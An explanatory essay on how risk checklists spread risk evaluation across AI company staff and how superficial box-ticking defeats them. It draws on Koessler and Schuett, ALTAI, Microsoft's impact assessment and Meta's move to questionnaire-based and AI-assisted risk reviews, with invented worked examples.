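# Risk checklists in AI companies: how they spread risk evaluation across staff and how superficial use defeats them

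## What a risk checklist is and who evaluates risk in an AI company

A risk checklist is a fixed set of questions that employees answer in a defined situation to judge whether a decision carries risk and whether it needs countermeasures. In an AI company, the situation might be the start of a training run or the publication of a research paper. Public bodies already publish such checklists, usually called impact assessments, for privacy and environmental harm.

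Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommended checklists to firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Their main reason was that a checklist lets a company involve all its employees in evaluating risk, rather than leaving it to one specialist team. They also noted that employees who find a checklist annoying may ignore it or fill it in superficially.

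### The three steps of risk assessment

ISO 31000:2018, an international risk management standard, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Koessler and Schuett illustrate the difference with a company that sells access to its language model through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. The company caps how many requests each customer may send in a given time.

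Identification means finding what could go wrong and where it could come from. Here, the risk is that users could get around the cap. Analysis means working out the risk's causes, consequences and likelihood. A user might open several accounts, steal other people's access keys or run one key on several devices at once, and could then collect enough of the model's answers to train a rival model. The analyst also looks at existing safeguards, such as limits per internet address or automatic alerts for odd usage.

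Evaluation is the step where somebody decides whether the company can accept the risk or has to treat it. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a textbook chapter, describes it as applying risk criteria to determine how large and how urgent a risk is. The company might accept an occasional evaded cap on a weak model, but not on a model that could help somebody design a pathogen. Risk checklists belong mainly to this step, although a good question will often bring up a risk that nobody had identified.

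To evaluate a risk, a company needs a limit to compare it with. Risk appetite is the amount of risk a company is willing to take, and risk tolerance is the amount it is able to bear. Koessler and Schuett assume that a company has already set both, and leave how to set them for later research.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't give a probability of such harm that it would accept. The scores cover only published commitments, so a company may have clearer internal limits. But if its engineers don't know those limits either, each of them has to answer a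 question like "is the remaining risk acceptable?" by their own standard, and two engineers could honestly give opposite answers about the same project.

### Memory aids and risk questionnaires

A risk checklist, in the sense used here, is a questionnaire. An engineer might have to answer "could this paper help somebody misuse our model?", which takes judgement because there is no known correct answer to recall. A pilot's checklist before take-off, by contrast, lists steps the pilot already knows how to carry out, because people forget steps when they are tired or interrupted.

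Koessler and Schuett implicitly relied on much the same distinction when they chose which techniques to review. They left out techniques meant to make people perform routine tasks reliably, because in 2023 AI companies seemed to have no routine task in which an employee's mistake could lead to catastrophe. They included checklists, but treated them as questionnaires. They added that companies should reconsider the omitted techniques if employees ever oversaw a dangerous AI system or its use.

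That condition may now be closer to being met. In December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to announce internal controls to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. If people have to operate such controls every day, memory aids will be useful in AI companies too.

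The distinction matters because much of the evidence about checklists comes from operating theatres and cockpits, where the lists are largely memory aids. Some of it also applies to AI companies, including findings about how people treat a form under time pressure. A nurse who ticks off a step nobody performed is doing much the same thing as an engineer who writes "no significant risk" without thinking, and probably for similar reasons.

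Findings about benefit carry over much less well. A memory aid works by making sure that a known step happens, and if the step is worth performing, a hospital may see the effect by comparing complications before and after. A questionnaire helps only if the person answering it recognises the risk, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a thoughtful answer prevented. Careless use is also harder to catch, because an observer can see whether a surgical team counted the sponges but not how long an engineer thought about misuse.

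Like Koessler and Schuett's proposal, other frameworks for assessing AI risk depend on judgement. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023) surveyed existing frameworks and found that they rely primarily on assessors' subjective answers to questions or checklists. It called for more objective tools.

### Who can evaluate risk

Many companies divide the work of risk management according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In this model, the people who make the product are responsible for its risks. In an AI company, a central team of risk specialists supports, monitors and challenges them. An internal audit function then examines whether this arrangement works and reports to the board of directors rather than to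 management.

Suppose an engineer at the company with the API wants to triple the cap for one large customer. The engineer knows the customer and the system and can decide in an afternoon, but has a reason to say yes because the customer is waiting. The central risk team knows more about misuse and has less to gain from the sale, but it cannot review every such request without delaying much of the company's work. Senior leadership will not hear about the request because its time goes to larger decisions, such as whether to release a new model. Internal auditors would not decide the case either, though they might review it as part of a sample months later and find out whether anybody had considered the risk.

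Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve AI companies. These policies are most complete on the role of leadership. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for their protocols on whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations, but leadership may decide without the group. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer counts as one of the decision-makers or as a check on them.

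The policies contain less detail about risk management below that level. No company described an established central risk function that coordinates all its risk management. The chip maker Nvidia came nearest, scoring 50% for mentioning teams that have the authority to intervene, and no other company scored above 25%. A company may well have such a team and not write about it. But someone has to write a checklist, read the answers and handle the hard cases, and most of these policies do not specify who would. They contain even less about researchers and engineers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Nvidia was again the exception, committing to build risk-aware practices into the daily work of its engineers, researchers and product managers.

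As Schuett describes the division of labour, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Completed checklists need the same independent review. Schuett expects a similar problem with companies' safety policies. Because pausing development is expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to find their safeguards adequate and may slip into a "box-ticking mindset". Auditors could check for this by sitting in on meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture an audit function, and that it works only as well as the people in it.

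Whether an audit detects superficial use of a checklist depends partly on what the auditors examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance, which includes release gates and escalation paths. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt development least, and they would presumably cover risk checklists. But an auditor who checks only that a procedure exists and that staff followed it on paper could pass a checklist that staff fill in without thinking. Anthropic's commitment to outside reviews, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so those reviews could miss the same problem.

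Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, but outside pressure is growing. According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. In the United States, the six companies in the White House agreement (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even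 if the companies keep every promise, they will have added people only at the centre and at the top, and the engineer with the impatient customer will still be deciding alone.

### What Koessler and Schuett propose

Checklists are meant for decisions like that one. Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and cut a list of more than 100 down to ten. Two of the ten are for risk evaluation. They strongly recommend the risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by how bad and how likely they are, and give the checklist the mildest of their three grades, "encourage".

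They reviewed the techniques without testing them, and they offer no figures on whether using a checklist in an AI company changes anyone's decisions. They describe their suggestions as fairly general and warn that the ten techniques together will not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

They say a checklist suits situations that come up often and may together affect the risk substantially, even if no single decision looks alarming. Their examples are choosing a research project, deciding how to train a model, publishing results, talking to outsiders and watching a deployed model for misuse. The company writes the questions once, and may attach rules to the answers or have a risk team review them.

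Koessler and Schuett list several benefits of risk checklists. Reusing a checklist may save time. All employees can take part in evaluating risk, and may become more alert to it in their everyday work. Perhaps the most attractive benefit is that the company can spread the work across its staff and still control the focus and substance of the evaluation, because it writes the questions.

One limit is that if a single team chooses the questions, everyone who uses the checklist inherits that team's blind spots. Koessler and Schuett accept that checklists tend to miss "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has thought of yet. Open-ended questions would help, since they allow answers that the writer did not foresee, but they take more expertise to answer well than yes/no questions. If the checklist depends too heavily on them, only specialists can fill it in, and the company again relies on specialists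 to evaluate risk.

Checklists also take time to write and add to the workload of everyone who has to use them, so Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping them as short and simple as possible and using them only where the benefit justifies the effort. To prevent superficial use, they suggest communicating the checklist's purpose well, but they cite no evidence that this works. They also recommend that companies monitor whether employees use checklists correctly and update the questions as they learn of new risks.

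They expect checklists to be more worthwhile in larger companies, which have more routine decisions that could affect risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that writing a checklist takes 100 hours, and that evaluating one decision takes a specialist five hours but an engineer with the checklist only one. Each use saves four hours, so 25 uses make up for the time spent writing it. A company with 500 such decisions a year would reach 25 uses in less than three weeks, while a start-up with ten a year would need two and a half years, by which time the questions would probably be out of date.

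The calculation leaves out the cases that specialists still have to look at. More importantly, the comparison is fair only if the engineer's one-hour evaluation is about as good as the specialist's five-hour one. An engineer who answers "no" to every question in five minutes saves even more time, and a manager who looks only at the hours would mistake this for an improvement.

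## From trigger to decision: how a checklist spreads risk evaluation across staff

A risk checklist has six parts: a trigger (an event that requires someone to fill it in), the questions, the person who answers them, rules for acting on the answers, a review, and a record. Some published checklists lack one or more of these. Even if all its staff answer thoughtfully, a company will miss risky decisions if the answers come too late or nobody reads them.

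### The trigger

To set a trigger, a company picks a type of event and decides who must answer the questions, and by when. Koessler and Schuett suggest finding suitable events by going through a taxonomy of risks or the stages of an AI system's life. They noted in 2023 that AI companies had concentrated on assessing risk before release. They wanted companies to start earlier, for instance before small training runs, the final large run and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples). Early triggers help because by the time a model is ready to launch, the company has already spent the money to build it, and anyone who finds a problem has to argue for throwing work away.

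A trigger can also come too early. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) tested a large set of questions on eight projects at an Australian research organisation. Teams on new projects could know little about how accurate their models would be, so questions about performance were of limited use. The researchers later matched each question to a stage of development, from planning to operation.

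Vague wording causes a different problem. If engineers must fill in the checklist "before any significant training run", each of them decides what counts as significant, and so makes a risk judgement before reaching the first question. A numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, removes that discretion, but an impatient team can split one large run into two smaller ones to stay below it. Some decisions, such as what to tell a researcher from another company during a chat, have no clear starting point, so few people fill in a form first.

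Projects also change after someone has answered the checklist. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), the company's internal rules for building AI systems, therefore adds an annual trigger. Teams must compare their systems with the company's definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year. A product that gets a new model every few months could change several times between these reviews.

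### The questions

Koessler and Schuett name three checklist formats: boxes to tick, yes/no questions and open questions. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) combine boxes and open questions in a form for AI safety researchers. They call it an x-risk sheet. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential.

The sheet has 15 questions, seven of which require a written answer. The researcher has to explain how the work should reduce existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, which background factors it affects indirectly (such as safety culture or the cost of safety features), and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. In another of the seven, the researcher has to play devil's advocate and name a way the work could speed up general AI capabilities or bring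 existential risks closer.

The other eight questions have boxes, and a tick generally counts against the work. For example, a researcher ticks one box if the results rest on strong theoretical assumptions and another if the method depends on human reliability. A third is for work that makes models less capable or less profitable, since competing companies would be tempted to drop it. Several boxes concern progress in general abilities such as planning, reasoning or efficiency.

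Hendrycks and Mazeika tell researchers to leave a box empty if the question does not apply. An empty box can therefore mean "no", "not applicable", or that the researcher never read the question. A yes/no question forces a choice, but a researcher can still choose "no" eight times in a few seconds.

In one of the example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in, the written answers disclose a concern that the tick boxes leave out. The sheet covers a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. In the devil's advocate answer, they say that the project modified a popular software library so that a language model could generate text more efficiently, and that this contributes to general capabilities research. Yet they leave the box for work that improves efficiency (among many other general goals) empty, and explain at the end of the sheet that the change was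 minor and that similar tools already existed. That may be a fair judgement, but a manager who only counted ticks would not know they had made it.

Koessler and Schuett recommend the questions in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) as a starting point for a company that is about to develop or deploy a system. The questions cover the type and size of possible harm to individuals, groups, organisations and society. The type might be harm to health, fundamental rights or national security, and the size might range from negligible harm to multiple fatalities. Answers on a scale are easier to compare than free text, and a company can set a rule for answers at the upper end. Koessler and Schuett add that the questions may need to be more concrete. An engineer deciding what training data to use gets little help from the question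 "Could this harm national security?"

The European Union's checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), covers more topics. Its questions fall under seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented the list in July 2020. More than 350 stakeholders had taken part in a pilot, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. After the pilot, the group shortened the list and added jumps between questions, according to the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

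*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reviews the list of that name and reproduces some of its questions. A team has to state whether the system has a stop button, whether anybody has attacked it to find weaknesses, and whether staff can trace which data led to a particular decision. Many of the questions concern procedures. A team can truthfully confirm that it has a process for monitoring whether the system meets its goals even if the system is doing harm, because the answer does not include what the monitoring found.

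Any checklist that tries to be complete becomes long. Lee and colleagues collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including ALTAI and Microsoft's impact assessment. They merged overlapping questions, added some from newer rules and ended up with 245. They then sorted these into three linked levels for different staff, so that nobody has to answer them all. For example, an executive might have to judge whether all users can understand a system's outcome. A manager then answers whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer answers whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

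Together, the lower-level answers are a crude measure for the question above them. This helps the company notice contradictions. If the executive answers "yes" and the developers answer "no", somebody has to explain the difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are mostly yes/no and may encourage a "checkbox mentality", so they want people to support their answers with evidence.

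### The person who answers

The answers are only as good as the knowledge of the person giving them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. If nobody can answer a question, the team should seek outside advice. This seems sensible for a product launch, but assembling such a team for a decision that comes up every week would take more time than a checklist could save.

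In the Australian trial, one to four members of each project answered questions in 90-minute interviews. The interviewers asked the general questions first and the detailed ones a few months later. One project leader, who was working on AI for drug discovery, had not considered what agreements with universities meant for the ownership of chemical formulas stored in their repositories until an interviewer's question brought it up. A questionnaire should help people notice problems they have overlooked, and it is encouraging that this one did so for somebody who knew the project well.

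But the leader was talking to a risk assessor, with at least one observer in the room. An employee alone with a form can stop thinking much sooner. Lee and colleagues also tested their own tool without a comparison group, so nobody knows whether an hour of unstructured conversation would have turned up the same problem. Some participants found the number of questions excessive.

The project leaders could answer at all three levels because they were researchers and their teams had little hierarchy. Lee and colleagues warn that in many commercial projects people may know only their own part. An engineer who works on training data may not know what the sales team has promised a customer. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", without an "I don't know" option, the engineer will have to guess.

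Staff may also have a reason to prefer one answer, like the engineer with the impatient customer. Radclyffe and colleagues accept that self-assessment makes ALTAI simple and cheap to use, but object that it breaks the auditing norm against people assessing their own work. A company that spreads evaluation across its staff cannot fully avoid this problem, and the remaining parts of a checklist exist largely to compensate for it.

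### Decision rules, review and the record

Koessler and Schuett describe two kinds of decision rule, one that forbids a step and one that requires the employee to consult management first. Microsoft's standard contains a rule of the second kind. Teams answer prompts in the impact assessment to determine whether their system counts as a "Sensitive Use", and if it does, they must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft explains in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a collection of company reports on managing AI risk, that sensitive uses include those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.

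Some checklists have no such rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that no single answer on their sheet is decisive, so the researcher has to weigh all 15. An organisation that completes ALTAI gets a chart of how well its system meets the seven requirements, along with recommendations. Radclyffe and colleagues criticise the tool for not showing how much each answer contributes to the result. They also object that it ignores how dangerous a system is, although an AI that controls an aircraft needs much stricter governance than one that allocates seats. A company that uses ALTAI would have to decide for itself which results should stop a project.

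One weakness of rules is that employees learn which answers cause delay. If "multiple fatalities" leads to a two-week wait and "serious harm to a few people" does not, some employees will convince themselves that the milder answer is correct.

Reviewing every completed checklist, whatever the answers, makes it harder for authors to avoid scrutiny by giving mild answers. A reviewer may notice that a mild answer does not fit the project description, even though no rule applies. Microsoft's published impact assessment template has a space near the top for the reviewers' names, so authors know from the start that somebody should read their answers. But a reviewer who receives twenty forms a day will skim them, and then both the author and the reviewer have used the checklist superficially.

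Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handled a face recognition case that an employee had submitted through a central tool. A designated colleague, the "Responsible AI Champ", gathers the facts with the central office and the project team, assesses the likely effects on people and looks for guidance from similar past cases. The case goes to a specialist group only if there is no earlier guidance or if it needs more expertise, so specialists don't have to decide the same question repeatedly.

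Staff can look up past cases only if those cases were recorded. For their trial, Lee and colleagues prepared the interview questions and a register with fields for each risk's description, causes, existing countermeasures and owner. Microsoft now has an internal workflow tool that brings together the requirements of its standard and supports documentation, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

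ALTAI results, by contrast, are available only to the user. This makes sense for a public website, where confidentiality may encourage honest answers. Inside a company, a central risk team that could not see the answers would not notice if everybody answered a question the same way. A record that contains only a name, a date and a tick has almost the same defect. Managers can use it to count completed checklists, but a high count can give them false assurance.

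### From checklist to referral: an invented case

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has found a way to fine-tune models with a tenth of the usual number of examples, and wants to publish it. The company requires a checklist before anybody submits a paper:

1. What could other people do with this work that they cannot do now? (open)
2. Does it make a general ability of AI models better or cheaper? (yes/no)
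3. Could somebody use it to give a freely downloadable model a dangerous skill, or to remove its safeguards? (yes/no/unsure)
4. How bad could the worst plausible misuse be? (negligible harm/harm to a few people/multiple fatalities)
5. How could publication backfire in a way that the other questions miss? (open)

If the researcher answers "yes" or "unsure" to question 3, or chooses "multiple fatalities" in question 4, she must wait for the central risk team's decision. Otherwise she may submit the paper at once, and the form goes into the record.

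She writes that small laboratories could adapt models cheaply, and answers "yes" to question 2. She answers "no" to question 3, because she has tested the method only on school mathematics, and "negligible harm" to question 4. Then she has to write something under question 5, and she realizes that nothing in the method is specific to mathematics. Somebody could use it with a few hundred examples from a laboratory manual. She changes her answer to question 3 to "unsure".

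This sends the case to the central risk team. A specialist finds a past decision about a similar but weaker method and asks the researcher to try hers on a harmless branch of chemistry. It works there almost as well as in mathematics. The team allows her to publish the main result but not the code or the exact settings. She loses ten days, and the paper becomes less useful to other researchers. The record contains the test, the reasons for the decision, and both of her answers to question 3. The team also adds a reminder to question 3 to consider untested subjects.

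If she had written "nothing comes to mind" under question 5, she could have submitted the paper that afternoon with the code attached. She would not have lied, and her form would have looked just like a colleague's form for a harmless paper.

### What the central team still controls

In this case the company decentralised the answering, but the central risk team still wrote the questions, chose the trigger and decided the referral. The team's influence may grow, because every employee who publishes now has to think about the subjects it selected. When the team improves question 3, everyone gets the better version the next day.

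A checklist also spreads the blind spots of the specialists who wrote it, because everyone who uses it misses the questions they left out. Without a checklist, different engineers overlook different things, and one of them may think of a risk that the specialists never considered. A checklist may make this less likely, because an engineer who has answered every question has some reason to feel finished.

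Published lists have such gaps. Radclyffe and colleagues consider ALTAI's scope very broad, but say it does not cover whether a system weakens competition in its market or gives its owner an unfair advantage there. Lee and colleagues found that most existing frameworks do not explicitly address whether people can challenge an AI system's decision. Only two of their five original sources, assessments from the Canadian government and the Australian state of New South Wales, had questions on it. Their own question bank therefore has only four questions on this subject. It has 57 on accountability, partly because recent laws and standards emphasise it. The number of questions on a topic depends heavily on what earlier authors and regulators thought of, and may have little to do with how much harm problems in that area could cause.

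Combining several lists fills only the gaps that they do not share. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that lists of worrying scenarios and their warning signs are never comprehensive, and that the most advanced AI systems may produce outcomes that nobody could have anticipated. If this is right, adding questions will not make a checklist complete.

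A company can leave room for concerns that the checklist's specific questions miss. The x-risk sheet ends by asking whether anything else is worth mentioning, and a company can let employees refer a case that worries them even when no answer requires it. Both measures depend on someone thinking of the concern unprompted.

### How many risky decisions a checklist catches

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on careful answers. Suppose staff make 5,000 decisions a year that might affect risk, and 50 of them are risky. Without a checklist, a central team reviews 300 randomly chosen decisions and recognises 90% of the risky ones among them. The team reviews 6% of all decisions, so on average it sees three risky ones and recognises 2.7.

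If the company uses a checklist instead, the number of risky decisions it catches is

**50 × c × a × s × r**

Here *c* is the share of risky decisions for which somebody fills in the checklist, *a* is the share of those checklists that people answer carefully, *s* is the chance that a careful answer flags the risk, and *r* is the chance that somebody acts on the flag. With *c* = 0.9, *a* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, the company catches 19.4 risky decisions a year, about seven times as many as the small team. It catches more even though a careful employee recognises a risk less reliably than a specialist, because employees look at nearly every decision and the specialists see only 6%.

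If only one checklist in ten gets a careful answer (*a* = 0.1), the company catches 2.4 risky decisions, fewer than the small team. The two methods catch the same number when *a* is 2.7 ÷ (50 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.11, so the checklist does worse than random reviews only if more than eight in nine employees answer carelessly. Managers who look only at completion would not notice if this happened, because they would see completed forms for 90% of decisions whether *a* was 0.8 or 0.1.

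Careful employees also raise false alarms. If they flag 5% of the 4,950 harmless decisions they consider, the central team receives about 178 unnecessary referrals a year (4,950 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05). About 22 justified referrals bring the total to 200, which is within the 300 cases the team can review. If employees flagged 15% of harmless decisions, the team would receive about 556 referrals and could review only 54% of them.

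The result changes with the assumptions:

| Method and assumption | Risky decisions caught per year |
|---|---|
| Team alone, 300 random reviews | 2.7 |
| Team alone, choosing cases three times as likely to be risky | 8.1 |
| Checklist, original values | 19.4 |
| Checklist, no question that fits 10 of the 50 risky decisions | 15.6 |
| Checklist, 15% false alarms and time for only 300 referrals | 10.5 |
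| Checklist, careful answers for only 40% of risky decisions | 9.7 |
| Checklist, careful answers for only 10% of risky decisions | 2.4 |

Experienced specialists would do better than random review because they would look first at the projects that worry them. If those projects were three times as likely to be risky as the average, the checklist would need careful answers in a third of cases to match the specialists. The value of *a* also has to hold for the risky decisions in particular. Staff might answer 80% of all checklists carefully and still rush the risky ones, for example because those projects have the tightest deadlines.

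In the table, the shared blind spot means that the company catches about four fewer risky decisions a year, but this average does not show how the misses are distributed. If no question fits ten of the risky decisions, the company will miss all ten every year until somebody adds a question that does. A team that reviews whole projects at random would catch one such decision about every two years, if it recognised the problem.

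The checklist also takes more staff time. If a specialist's review takes five hours and a careful answer takes one, as in the earlier example, the 3,600 careful answers and 200 referrals take about 4,600 hours, compared with 1,500 for the 300 random reviews. In 4,600 hours, specialists could review 920 random decisions and catch about eight risky ones. The checklist would still catch about twice as many, instead of seven times as many.

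Finally, the formula counts every risky decision equally. A company that fears catastrophe should care more about missing one decision that could cause it than about missing ten lesser ones. If the most dangerous decisions tend to be the most novel, the checklist is also least likely to contain a suitable question for them.

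## Questionnaires that AI companies ask their own teams to fill in

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also develops AI models, moved most of its product risk evaluation from central reviewers to the teams that build the products, who now fill in a questionnaire. This is much the same change as the one made by the company in the calculation above. It is better documented publicly than any similar change at another AI company, although mostly through leaked documents and Meta's own announcements.

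### Meta's move from reviewers to a questionnaire

For years, teams of reviewers at Meta checked whether new features could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false or toxic content, and engineers could not release a feature until the reviewers agreed. People did almost all of this work, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, published in May 2025. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to review its products for privacy.

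According to internal documents obtained by NPR, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

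The product team therefore describes the project, decides whether a specialist should review it, and confirms that it has done what the system required. In the publication example above, a rule sent the researcher's case to the central risk team as soon as she answered "unsure". At Meta, a team with the same doubt might have to ask for a review that would delay its own launch.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and wanted to simplify decisions. An employee who knew the process told NPR that the change sped up in April and May. The European Union was a partial exception because Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and user data there. If the Irish office still relies more on human reviewers, Meta could compare the two methods on similar products, which would be more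 informative than anything it has published so far.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that technology could now handle many routine risk decisions, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". He did not say how many jobs were cut, but *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, cites reports of more than 100. The blog's writer believes that these teams handled Meta's obligations under a second FTC settlement, from 2019, in which the company paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039. He or she doubts that AI took the jobs, and finds it plausible that Meta had simply tidied up its processes after several years of erratic hiring and growth.

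A company that dismisses specialists because a questionnaire handles the routine cases has fewer people left for the difficult ones. In the calculation above, this shortage became a problem once false alarms were common.

In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Meta's March 2026 account of its own process, Protti writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. AI can now fill in much of the documentation in advance, identify applicable legal requirements, and scan product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases, Protti says, AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

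This sounds more cautious than the process in NPR's documents, where most teams get a decision without any human review. Both descriptions could be accurate if the experts check only a sample, but Protti does not say what share they check. Checking every decision would be possible. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them. Spending half an hour on each of the 27,000 automated decisions would take experts 13,500 hours, or about eight people working full time. Half an hour may be too little to find a problem that the form does not mention, but a company of Meta's size could afford more than eight people.

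### Whether product teams can judge their own risks

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their employer neither evaluates them mainly on privacy nor gives them an incentive to prioritize it. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments of this kind had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". This is a former employee's recollection, without figures or named cases, and Krieger left before the new process began. Still, Krieger describes the same superficial use that Koessler and Schuett warned about, at a company that develops AI.

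Krieger saw room to streamline Meta's reviews and did not oppose automation as such. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automated systems could reduce duplicated work, and companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, with people overseeing it.

Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of each new Meta product regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those products had been through the old process, and human reviewers had either missed the problems or failed to get them fixed. A questionnaire should be compared with the reviewers Meta actually had, who were presumably overworked and sometimes overruled.

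Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". According to documents NPR saw, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a small change to a teenager's settings page may well be harmless. The harder problem is knowing which decisions are low-risk. If the system relies on the product team's answers, a team that carelessly describes a risky feature as routine gets a decision based on that wrong description, and specialists don't review the feature. Under the old process, a careless form still went to a reviewer, who could ask what the feature did.

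Having AI fill in the forms from project documents might reduce this problem, since the software has no launch date to meet. It might also make the problem worse, because the team would then only have to approve a completed form. Only experiments could show which effect is larger.

Meta also said that it audits the automated decisions on projects that nobody reviews by hand. Suppose one in 200 of the 27,000 automated decisions each year overlooks a serious risk, or 135 in total. An audit of 500 randomly chosen decisions would include two or three of these. The auditors could notice the missed risks only if they examined the products themselves, rather than just comparing each decision with its form.

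TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) repeats another statement from Meta, that it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme. Most of that money was spent under the old process, so it has little bearing on whether the new one works.

### What Meta has measured

There appear to be no public figures on how well the questionnaire works. In the article, Protti promises "dramatically better outcomes", and the October memo refers to more accurate and reliable ones, but neither document contains a number, and the critics have no figures either. Meta could count how often auditors overturn an automated decision, how often product teams ask for a human review, and how many problems are found after launch. There also seems to be no later news about the programme. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content,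 Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is handing more of its content moderation and advertising review to language models, but that is a separate process.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a related system that reviews changes to Meta's software. It filters proposed changes by author and source, scores their risk, has a language model review them and runs automatic checks. If a change passes, the system adds it to Meta's code without waiting for a human reviewer. By May 2026 it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. Compared with other changes, those it reviewed were reversed a third as often and caused production incidents (failures in live services) a fiftieth as often.

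These ratios are impressive, but the system is meant for low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents even if the review adds nothing. The comparison does show that Meta could automate many reviews without an obvious rise in failures. That result transfers poorly to the product questionnaire. The code review system reads the code itself, so a programmer cannot get a risky change through by describing it mildly. A bad code change also often breaks something within days, so Meta learns that the review failed, whereas harm to teenagers from a new feature may take years to establish and may never be traced to one decision.

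### Microsoft's impact assessment

The impact assessment in Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard takes much more work to fill in. The team building a system completes it early, typically while still defining what the product should do, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team then has to update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The last two requirements catch some changes that an annual review would find too late, but a team that switches to a more capable model without changing the intended uses or release stage can wait for the annual update.

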